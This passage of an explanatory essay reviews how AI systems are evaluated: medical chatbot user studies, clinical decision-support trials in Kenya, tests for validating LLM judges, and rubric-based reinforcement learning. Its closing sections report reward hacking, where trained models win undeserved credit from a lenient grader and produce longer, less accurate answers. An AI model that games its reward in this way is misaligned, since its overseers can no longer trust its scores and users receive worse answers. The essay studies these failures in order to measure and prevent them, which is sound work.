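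Two of Pierson and colleagues' checks make this explanation less likely. In the first, they trained the network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. Predicted pain still accounted for 31 per cent of the racial gap on average, compared with 7 per cent for the grade. In the second, the network trained without Black patients could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, but it still did better than the grade. Clues from the clinics may have contributed to the original 43 per cent, but they probably don't explain most of it.

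The rest of the gap could come from outside the knee, or from parts of the knee that an X-ray doesn't show. Hill and colleagues' own network explained 14 per cent of the variance in pain, and they treat such figures as a minimum for how much of the pain starts in the knee. Better images could raise the figure. But it is a minimum only if the network isn't using clues like those in the beer example.

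Patients are the best judges of how much a knee hurts, much as TREC's assessors are the best judges of what they were searching for. But patients have no special authority on the cause of the pain, which affects the choice of treatment because surgery can repair a joint but can't treat stress. Pierson and colleagues calculated that replacing the grade with predicted pain would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for joint replacement from 11 to 22 per cent. Someone would have to measure the patients' pain after those operations to learn whether they helped.

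### A chatbot alone and a chatbot with a user

A rubric that grades a chatbot's reply doesn't measure what the user does next. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They named the conditions they thought relevant and chose a course of action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

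The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition to the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one (95 per cent interval 1.45 to 2.13). The four groups did not differ reliably on the course of action, and about 43 per cent of all answers were right.

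Information was lost in both directions between users and models. Of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with a message that left out important details. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Of the conditions that users listed in their final answers, 39 per cent were correct, so users did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

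Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time. Their success on a given scenario was also unrelated to how well real people did on it.

Using real users made this a much better test of whether the advice helps people, but doctors still wrote the answer key. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action, and four others listed the relevant conditions. If those doctors were too quick to send people to hospital, participants who sensibly decided to stay at home would have been marked wrong. The participants also weren't ill, so the study couldn't measure recovery.

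Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024. Models have improved greatly since then, and a newer one might ask for the details that users leave out. Higher scores for a model tested alone can't show that it does, because the 2024 models already scored above 90 per cent at naming a relevant condition when tested alone, and people did no better with their help.

### Better notes and similar recoveries in Kenya

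Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI advice during real patient visits. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most of its patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the officers' notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it finds. The officers can ignore its advice.

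*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given half the clinicians access to the tool. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. OpenAI also selected 108 physicians, who read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits and rated the care without knowing who had used the tool. Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit to ask whether they felt better.

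*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 clinics with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. Six Kenyan family physicians judged which cases counted as treatment failure within 14 days, the trial's main measure, and also rated the notes from 2,000 visits.

| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
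|---|---|---|
| Physicians' ratings of treatment | 12.7% fewer errors with the tool (6.8 to 18.3%) | 1.71 times the odds of a better rating with the tool (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Patients' health | Not feeling better: 3.8% with the tool, 4.3% without (p = 0.23) | Treatment failure: 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without; adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Patients with follow-up data | About 39% | About 99% |

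In both studies, physicians judged care to be better with the tool, but patients' health did not reliably differ. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre whose members worked on the trial, put the physicians' verdict in the headline of *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) and the patients' results in the text.

One explanation is that the ratings overstate the benefit. The physicians judged written notes, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the first study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who gives the same care but records it more fully may seem to have made fewer errors. The raters also disagreed a good deal about whether a visit contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29).

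GPT-4.1's ratings of the notes showed a 21.5 per cent fall in treatment errors, compared with 12.7 per cent in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Clinicians had been revising their notes to satisfy one OpenAI model, and another, GPT-4.1, then graded them.

The other explanation is that short-term recovery is not a sensitive enough measure to show the benefit. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that physicians found a treatment error in more than half the visits without the tool. Yet only 4.3 per cent of the patients who answered the phone were not feeling better. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough or a fever recover whatever the clinician does, and an unnecessary antibiotic rarely does visible harm within eight days.

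The trial's result for treatment failure is also hard to interpret, because the clinics contributed very uneven numbers of patients to the two groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the group without it. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower. The interval for the adjusted result still runs from a 45 per cent reduction in the odds to an 8 per cent increase.

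### Why outcomes are slow and noisy

Rare outcomes require very large trials. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual level of significance, a trial needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients in each group. Agweyu and colleagues planned for the tool to halve failures, from 2 to 1 per cent. Their results instead suggest about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which would be a fall from 2 to 1.5 per cent. For that difference, the formula gives about 10,800 patients per group. The trial's planners also multiplied by 1.5, because patients of the same clinician tend to resemble one another, and allowed for losing a tenth of the patients. With those allowances, the total is about 36,000, nearly four times the size of the trial. For hospital admissions and deaths, simulations pointed to more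 than 100,000. The physicians' ratings, by contrast, showed a clear difference with 2,000 sets of notes.

A developer who wants to improve a model every few weeks can't wait for trials of that size, so it makes sense to use expert ratings in between. But the Kenyan results suggest that an improvement in the ratings may not carry over to patients.

Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri listened to an infant's heart after a prompt from AI Consult and heard a sign of a congenital defect, which a specialist confirmed. Njeri believes she would have missed it on any other day. One case can't show how often this happens, but a child sent home with an undetected heart defect might well seem fine two weeks later.

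Expert opinion can also enter through the definition of the outcome. In the trial, treatment failure included death, emergency care and returning with the same symptoms, but also a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. The six physicians did not know which patients' clinicians had used the tool, but they could still have shared a view of good prescribing with the people who wrote the tool's underlying guidelines.

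### Outcomes, experiences and preferences

An outcome is what happens to a patient's health, such as recovery, death or pain a year after surgery. Only the patient can report some outcomes. A reported experience is how the care seemed to the patient, including whether the clinician listened and explained clearly. A stated preference is what the patient says they would choose or give up when given different options.

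A patient's outcome and experience can both be good even when the patient, if informed, would have preferred a different treatment decision. Suppose a patient with a viral cough receives an antibiotic, gets better within a week and is pleased with the visit. The drug did nothing for the virus, and if the clinician had explained this, the patient might have preferred not to pay for it.

Korom and colleagues found that 7.9 per cent of patients given a medicine that physician raters judged inappropriate sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3 per cent of patients given only appropriate medicines. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the study, and the two groups may have had different illnesses. They interpret the difference as a response to whether patients got the medicine they felt they needed. If so, a model trained to keep patients from going elsewhere might learn to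 recommend unnecessary drugs.

Patient satisfaction did not differ between the groups in the later trial either. Agweyu and colleagues surveyed 826 patients, and the median score was 4 out of 5 both with and without the tool. Patients never saw the tool, and they usually can't tell whether a diagnosis is right.

Choosing an outcome also involves deciding what matters. The trial's main measure counted a death and a return visit as one failure each, though few patients would weigh them equally. It left out money, although patients paid about 15 cents less per visit for antibiotics with the tool, and running the model cost about 4 cents. For people who pay in cash, that saving may matter even if they recover no faster.

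Researchers could test whether doctors know what their patients value by asking patients to rank what matters to them before treatment, asking their doctors to predict the rankings, and comparing the two. Neither Penda study reports what patients had hoped to get from their visit. Physicians in the ClinAlign project chose between AI answers that users had also compared, but they picked the answers they thought were better rather than predicting the users' choices.

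Stated preferences also have limits. Someone deciding whether to have a knee replacement knows how much the knee hurts and how much a month off work would cost, but has to learn from other people's outcomes how likely the operation is to relieve the pain.

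## LLM judges: agreement with experts and tests by controlled edits

Patients' outcomes can take weeks or years to appear, so developers usually approve an LLM judge by comparing it with experts. The experts label a sample of answers, and the judge passes if it agrees with them about as well as they agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, people who labelled the same items agreed with one another 88.9 per cent of the time and with the judge 86.7 per cent of the time. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges in two steps. The scores of 36 judges correlated with people's at 0.80 or more, and 27 of those also agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with one another.

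The way agreement is measured can favour the judge. For *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts checked three judges, and each judge's agreement with the experts fell within the range of agreement between pairs of experts. But the main comparison was between each judge and the experts' combined labels, which are less noisy than one expert's.

### Pairs, scores and rankings

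Many LLM judges compare two answers instead of scoring one. Their pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which they pick the answer that people preferred. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations with human votes, *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that people agreed with one another 82.7 per cent of the time, while four LLM judges agreed with people between 55.6 and 71.9 per cent.

Norman and colleagues found that correcting for chance lowered agreement by 34 to 41 points for their 21 judges on MT-Bench. Drops that large imply chance agreement of roughly 70 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the verdicts as balanced between the first answer, the second and a tie.

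A judge can also be right about most answers and still give a system the wrong overall score. If the judge marks each answer correct or incorrect, then

judge's score − human score = false passes − false fails

where both terms on the right are shares of all answers. A judge that agrees with people on 92 per cent of answers is wrong about 8 per cent. If half of its errors are false passes, the overall score is exactly right. If they all are, the score is 8 points too high.

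Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Judging the Judges*, using trivia questions on which human graders agreed almost perfectly. Nine language models answered 400 questions, and even the best judges gave some models scores up to 5 points away from the human graders' scores. They also report gaps of more than 10 points for some judges with over 90 per cent agreement. By the formula above, that is possible only if the agreement figure is an average over several models and the gap is for a single model.

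Ranking the models was easier than judging individual answers. A simple rule that checked whether an answer contained the reference answer matched people on individual answers much less well than the best judges did, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did (rank correlation 0.99). As in search evaluation, errors that affected every system alike did not change the order. The nine models also differed a good deal in ability, which makes a high rank correlation easier to reach.

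### Could the judge replace an expert?

A fixed pass mark such as 80 per cent is arbitrary, because a good expert may not reach it on a hard task either. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that instead compares the judge with each human rater in turn. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items. For example, if three housing lawyers and an LLM judge each marked 100 answers good or bad, the test would compare the judge with each lawyer.

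1. Set aside one of the lawyers, A.
2. For each answer, work out what share of the other two lawyers gave the same mark as A, and what share gave the same mark as the judge.
3. Count the answers on which the judge did at least as well as A, and those on which A did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both. If the two tie on 70 answers, the judge does better on 12 and A does better on 18, the judge's figure is 82 per cent and A's is 88 per cent.
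4. Subtract an allowance from A's figure, because the judge is cheaper, and test whether the judge's figure is reliably above the result. Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 20 points for experts, 15 for trained raters and 10 for crowd workers.
5. Repeat this for the other lawyers, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

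In this example, the judge beats A even though A was closer to the other lawyers on more of the answers. If the allowance were 10 points instead of 20, the same 100 answers would be too few to show that the judge was good enough, and the judge would lose to A.

Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Success depended on the task. For example, when rating images of skin lesions, the models passed on colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

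Calderon and colleagues also prove that when the labels are categories, a judge that always gives the majority's label gets a perfect score. A judge that copied the majority of the three lawyers would therefore score perfectly even on answers where the majority was wrong about what tenants needed. They allow researchers who know the task well to act as raters, which could include the people who wrote the rubric.

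Teams with only one trusted expert can use another version of the test, which checks whether the judge or a group of non-experts comes closer to that expert's labels. If the expert were the housing lawyer and the non-experts were tenants, the test would count every disagreement between them against the tenants.

The original test requires the same raters to label every item, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by a tenth. In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, the judge passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each judge used its best prompt.

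One dataset of labelled images came with separate correct answers. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average human rater, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works on a task where people are right 94 per cent of the time. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect errors that the judge shares with its human raters.

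### When more than one label is defensible

Careful people can disagree on questions such as whether a reply is offensive. Replacing their labels with a majority vote hides this disagreement, and an LLM judge can then pass by agreeing with the largest group.

Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group of raters. They tried this on conversations that people had rated for safety, with 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed with all the raters pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. A model is more likely to fail by chance when it takes 13 tests, but chance alone is a less likely explanation for three models failing in the same group.

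Under their second method, a judge also fails if it makes the labels much more uniform than people's. This matters because adding the judge had raised agreement in 49 of the 71 passes, which may mean less noise or the loss of a minority's view. A third idea, which Omar and colleagues leave for future work, is to compare the judge's whole distribution of labels with people's. If six people in ten consider a reply safe, a judge that matches them would label it safe about six times in ten.

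Calderon and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to minority opinions in some tasks, such as labelling hate speech, where the one rater who notices the offence often belongs to an underrepresented group. Someone still has to decide which groups to test and which minorities to weight more heavily.

### Criteria that change during grading

These tests assume that people know what they want before they start labelling. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers of language-model products set up automatic checks. Most worked on a task where a model had to extract up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. They marked its outputs good or bad while a tool generated checks and looked for those that best matched their marks.

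Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of mistakes they had not expected, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of the two also gave some bad marks just to stay consistent with earlier ones. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover many of their criteria while grading, and Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes "criteria drift".

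Labels from the start and end of a session may therefore follow different rules. A judge that applied the final criteria perfectly would disagree with some early labels, and a judge tuned to the early labels would apply rules the labeler had since abandoned. Regrading the whole sample at the end fixes this for those outputs, but a new model may make new kinds of mistakes that lead the labeler to change the criteria again. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely. Their participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so the study can't show how long the drift lasts.

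The drift also makes a rise in agreement harder to interpret. Changing "all" to "most" may correct a rule that was too strict, or it may lower the standard to what the model can manage. Either can increase agreement between the rubric and its author. Someone would have to ask the people who use the extracted names whether the extra items cause them trouble to find out which happened.

### Edits that should and should not change the verdict

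An agreement test also depends on which answers happen to be in the sample. If few of them differ only in how far they go beyond the evidence, the test can't show whether the judge notices that difference. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, created such differences by editing sentences. They measured two things:

S = the share of edits that leave the construct unchanged after which the judge keeps its verdict

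R = the share of edits that alter the construct after which the judge changes its verdict

Suppose an LLM judge has to decide whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, and past cases support the sentence "Courts may side with tenants whose heating has been off for a month" but not the same sentence without "may".

A judge that approves everything misses the edit because it approves both sentences. It also keeps its verdict through every harmless rewording, so its R is 0 and its S is 1. A judge that reverses its verdict whenever the wording changes would catch the missing "may", but it would also reverse its verdict if someone only reordered the first sentence, so its R is 1 and its S is 0. A high value of either number therefore places no limit on the other.

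Chen and colleagues edited scientific sentences in seven ways that should change a judge's verdict. Four widened the scope of the claim, for example by changing "some" to "all", and three made it stronger, for example by deleting "may". They also made harmless edits to the formatting, the formality or the order of clauses. One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them, and the judges came from other families.

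Three people then read each of 478 pairs of sentences with the supporting evidence, without knowing which sentence had been edited. They decided which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported, and any two of them agreed about 85 per cent of the time. An edit entered the test only if a majority confirmed its intended effect, which left 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that should not.

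The study covered seven judges and four domains. Each judge gave a graded score, and the researchers chose a cut-off for each judge that kept S at 0.90 or higher. At those cut-offs, S averaged 0.945 and R averaged 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the edits that should have changed their verdicts.

| | R |
|---|---|
| Best judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.561 |
| Worst judge (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.093 |
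| Edits that widened the claim, all judges | 0.383 |
| Edits that strengthened the claim, all judges | 0.262 |
| Removing a hedge such as "may", all judges | 0.210 |

All seven judges detected wider claims more often than stronger ones, although the two rates were almost equal for Llama 4 Scout. A developer who used such a judge as a reward model would often fail to penalise an AI system for sounding more certain than its evidence allows.

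The high S is partly a result of the design, since the researchers chose the cut-offs to produce it. The low R is a real finding, but it also depends on the cut-offs. A judge may have lowered its score for an overstated claim, but not enough to pass the cut-off, and this counted as a miss. Most of the seven judges were small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may detect more of these claims. Chen and colleagues write in the abstract that pressure to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but they explain later that they have not measured this.

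### Labels that surface features can predict

Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier tests missed the problem because judges may be able to match many public labels without understanding the answers. Using five public label sets, they trained simple classifiers on surface features such as length, punctuation and short sequences of letters, then tested them on answers held out from training. Four of the sets contain pairs of answers, for which guessing would be right half the time.

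| Label set | Source of the labels | Labels that surface features predicted |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | How the pair was built | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | How the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pair was built | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |

RewardBench was designed to stop judges from scoring well just by preferring long answers, but it overcorrects. A rule that always picks the shorter answer is right 59.7 per cent of the time. RM-Bench is the least vulnerable to such shortcuts because it varies the style of both answers in each pair.

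Chen and colleagues propose reporting validation power, which is how much better people do on a label set than a program that sees only surface features. *Rating Roulette* reports 82.7 per cent for people on MT-Bench, which would put them only about 15 points above such a program. This comparison is rough because the two studies may have treated ties differently. Still, matching 70 per cent of MT-Bench's votes does not show that a judge understood the answers.

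Surface features can also correlate with real quality, as length does in essays. Chen and colleagues could compare classifiers across sets in only two cases. In both, classifiers trained on one set did much worse on another, so they had partly learned the quirks of the set they were trained on.

### What people still decide

Human annotators still set the standard in the controlled-edit test by deciding which edits should change the verdict. Their task is narrower than judging a whole answer, and they can check a claim against the evidence. But if the annotators and the judge share a mistaken idea of what the evidence supports, the test won't detect the error.

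Annotators disagreed even about some of the harmless edits, such as those that changed "aerosols" to a phrase like "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". One annotator often thought this changed the claim, while the other two almost never did. The written instructions had not covered this case, and Chen and colleagues excluded both kinds of edit that lengthened a sentence.

For the housing chatbot, some edits would need little human judgment. If someone changes the deadline for replying from 14 days to 40, the right answer can be checked against the statute. If someone adds a prediction about the court, the lawyer would expect the score to fall, but a tenant might expect it to rise. R would be the same either way, because it counts only whether the verdict changed. A low R can therefore reveal that a judge ignores predictions, but R can't show whether tenants should get them, even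 when it is high.

### Related models and screening without labels

*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that LLM judges also tended to favour student models trained on data that the judge or a related model had written. This happened when the judge and the model that wrote the data were the same, when one was derived from the other, and when they belonged to the same family. The study found this bias harder to detect than previously known ones. One reason may be that the student can come from an unrelated family, so comparing its name with the judge's would not reveal the connection.

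Because expert labels are expensive, some teams now screen judges before asking experts to grade anything. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues did this for a chatbot that coaches dental hygiene students, in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). They first looked for missing, impossible or constant scores, then compared three locally run judges with two commercial ones. They also checked whether any judge favoured its own model family or the source of the training data, and whether the choice between two coaching models depended on the judge.

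The screening found faults that did not show in the raw scores. Some of one coaching model's answers had been cut short, and one commercial judge reported invented facts that no other judge found. Two of the local judges met the standard for similarity to the commercial judges on six of seven measures.

That standard was lenient. A judge met it unless the data showed that it was less similar to the commercial judges than they were to each other, so a poor judge would have been more likely to meet it with less data. DeShong and colleagues caution that meeting the standard is not evidence of equivalence, and that the judges may share a bias.

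Agreement between judges can also rise for reasons unrelated to quality. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), judges graded how well AI agents used software tools. They agreed with one another 79.1 per cent of the time when they had the correct answers and 92.6 per cent when they did not. The study attributes the increase to a prompt that led the judges to use a narrower range of verdicts. Screening judges by agreement would have favoured those without the answers.

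DeShong and colleagues have proposed, but not yet carried out, a final stage in which dental hygiene experts would grade the coaching without seeing the judges' scores. A judge would pass if its agreement with the experts was indistinguishable from their agreement with one another.

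## Training on rubrics: what optimisation reveals that agreement does not

Experts who check an LLM judge usually grade answers from a model not yet trained to score well with that judge. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, which Gunjal and colleagues used on medical and scientific questions, the model writes several answers to each question and the judge scores them against a rubric. The training algorithm uses these scores as rewards, making higher-scoring answers more likely. After enough rounds, the model writes answers unlike any in the experts' sample, and the judge may be much less accurate on them.

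### How training magnifies a small error

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from a standard formula for the result of ideal training:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(r/β)

Here r is the answer's score and β sets the penalty for departing from the original model. A smaller β means harder training.

Suppose the only flaw in the housing chatbot's rubric is that it gives higher scores to answers that recite every statute and deadline in housing law without identifying the ones that apply to the tenant. Two answers in 100 do this and score 1, while the other 98 are sound and score 0.7. All 100 pass the rubric and the lawyer fails only the two recitations, so the rubric and the lawyer agree on 98 per cent of answers. With β = 0.1, training makes a recitation e³ (about 20) times more likely relative to a sound answer, so recitations become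 29 per cent of the output. With β = 0.05, they become 89 per cent.

Errors about the highest-scoring answers therefore do the most damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculate that a reward can misgrade most answers and still train a model almost perfectly, as long as it ranks the best tenth correctly. A reward that is wrong about the best answers may seem to work early in training but fail later.

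They also found that rubrics were least accurate on strong answers, where accuracy mattered most. When GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics from the questions alone, they gave the higher score to the answer GPT-4.1 preferred in 66.2 per cent of pairs from a weaker model, but the figure was 40.3 per cent for pairs from a stronger model. Ties counted as errors, so the rubrics weren't necessarily worse than guessing, but they often gave two good answers the same score. Refining the rubrics by comparing strong answers raised the figure to between 46 and 49 per cent, and with several rounds of refinement, the performance of models trained on them held up for longer.

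The experiment used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to choose the winners, to keep out differences of taste, but this also hides any mistakes GPT-4.1 makes in both roles. The models' scores on HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, are better evidence. They rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones.

### Vanguard's query rewriter

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment at the investment company Vanguard. They trained a small language model to rewrite users' questions as search queries, and kept the search engine and the model that answers from its results fixed.

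Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2, according to whether the passages each one retrieved answered the question. They had the correct answers in front of them, so these grades depended less on taste than the lawyer's marks do. The experts also explained their grades, and the team turned the explanations into four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning of the question | 0.35 |
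| Includes the key names, dates and terms | 0.25 |
| Adds specific words that narrow the search | 0.25 |
| Is a clean, single-line query | 0.15 |

An LLM judge gives each criterion 0, 1 or 2, and the rubric score is the weighted average divided by 2. A rewrite with full marks except for a 1 on specific words scores 0.875. The reward combined this score with retrieval success, which depended on how many of the top passages contained the correct answer and how high they ranked:

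R = a × retrieval score + (1 − a) × rubric score

The team tried values of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55 for a.

Before training, the team checked the judge's scores against what it calls held-out labels from the experts, but it reports no agreement figure. The examples in the judge's prompt came from the same 100 labels, so it is doubtful that all of them were held out. A caption describes the prompt's criteria as a "domain-general" version for the pilot, which a team working in a specialist field would replace with an expert-derived rubric, so it is unclear how much of the experts' specialist knowledge the experiment tested.

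The evidence from outside the rubric is more useful. Recall@3 is the share of questions for which one of the top three passages contains the answer.

| Search query | Recall@3 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, unchanged | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| Rewriter trained on hit-or-miss retrieval | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Rewriter trained on graded retrieval score | 71.9% | 82.0% |
| Rewriter trained on graded retrieval score and rubric | 73.6–74.0% | 83.9% |

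The "up to 6%" improvement in the abstract compares the rubric reward with the hit-or-miss reward, which produced worse queries than leaving the question unchanged. Compared with the unchanged question, the rubric-trained rewriter gained about 2 points in the top three and less than 1 in the top ten. With 9,000 test questions, a 2-point gap is unlikely to come from the choice of questions. Each setting had only one training run, but all three rubric weightings gave similar results.

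Retrieval success made up 55 to 85 per cent of the reward, so Recall@3 is not independent of the training objective. The rewriter trained on retrieval alone is a useful control because it had the same retrieval objective without the rubric. It did no better than the unchanged question, and it seemed to learn its target too narrowly. When the team trained it on the top ten results and tested it on the top three, its recall fell to 69.0 per cent, while the rubric-trained versions stayed near 73.6.

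Two other language models, given a reference answer for each question but not the rubric, then rated the final answers from 1 to 10. For answers based on three passages, the average rating was 7.43 after training on retrieval alone and about 7.55 after adding the rubric. Both models rated every rubric-trained version higher. The gain is small, however, and Bansal and colleagues report no ratings for the unchanged question.

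This is reasonable evidence that the rubric rewarded something real. But the test used Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge questions with known answers. It didn't include clients asking an investment company about retirement savings, who may need answers that depend on their circumstances. Bansal and colleagues warn that the experts' blind spots could pass into the rewriter, and that agreement with held-out expert labels isn't evidence of safety or fairness.

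### Grader error in Scale AI's experiments

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, obtained much less reassuring results at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what it stands for. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. Their reward formula gives credit for meeting positive criteria and for avoiding negative ones:

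R = (Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)) / Σ |wₖ|

The first sum covers criteria with positive weights and the second covers criteria with negative weights. The value of gₖ is 1 if the grader finds that criterion k holds. If the housing rubric gives 5 points for the statute, 3 for the deadline and −2 for predicting the outcome, an answer that includes the statute, omits the deadline and doesn't predict the outcome earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. In the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues used, every weight was positive, so the second sum was always zero.

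They trained with two graders, the cheap GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and checked both against a panel of three more capable models. Every 25 training steps, they looked for criteria that the grader now marked as met but had not at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ wₖNₖJₖ / Σ wₖNₖ

Nₖ is 1 for newly credited criteria and 0 otherwise. Jₖ is 1 if all three panel members say the criterion is not met. If a model gains credit for three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and all three panel members reject the one worth 3, the rate is 30 per cent.

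| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit in about a tenth of its medical verdicts. By the end of training, almost two thirds of the new credit was undeserved. The most common mistake was crediting an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that gave the deadline but not the required explanation. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

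The exploitation rate somewhat exaggerates the effect of training. Verdicts on borderline criteria can change by chance from one check to the next, and these changes make up more of the new credit as genuine improvement slows. But other evidence also suggests exploitation. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, so training helped at first, but the reward could not be used to tell when to stop.

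Agreement with human experts would have given little warning. On a separate set of medical answers, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 76.3 against experts, and GPT-OSS-120B had 80.2, about the same as the panel members. A team might reasonably have accepted a score four points lower for a much cheaper grader.

### Gaps in the rubric

A better grader can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. To look for such gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the stronger grader and had the three panel models compare its answers with the original model's. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without it, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. They also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7, and did the same for answers to HealthBench questions:

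| Quality | Original, medical prompts | Trained, medical prompts | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The trained model's answers were almost three times as long. An LLM classifier found that 90.2 per cent of the rubric weight was for things to include, such as facts, lists and disclaimers, and 8.6 per cent was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of desired items that the model included rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of errors and unwanted content that it avoided fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. This fits the idea that the rubrics rewarded length and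 did little to discourage mistakes, but the researchers didn't test it by training on a more balanced rubric.

Language models, rather than experts, generated the training rubrics, but the results with HealthBench's physician-written rubrics suggest that this only partly explains the decline. Excluding ties, judges using the physicians' criteria preferred the trained model on 68 per cent of prompts, while judges without them preferred the original on 57 per cent. In the physicians' rubrics, 76.1 per cent of the weight was on things to include. The researchers used these rubrics only for evaluation, so the experiment doesn't show what training on them would do.

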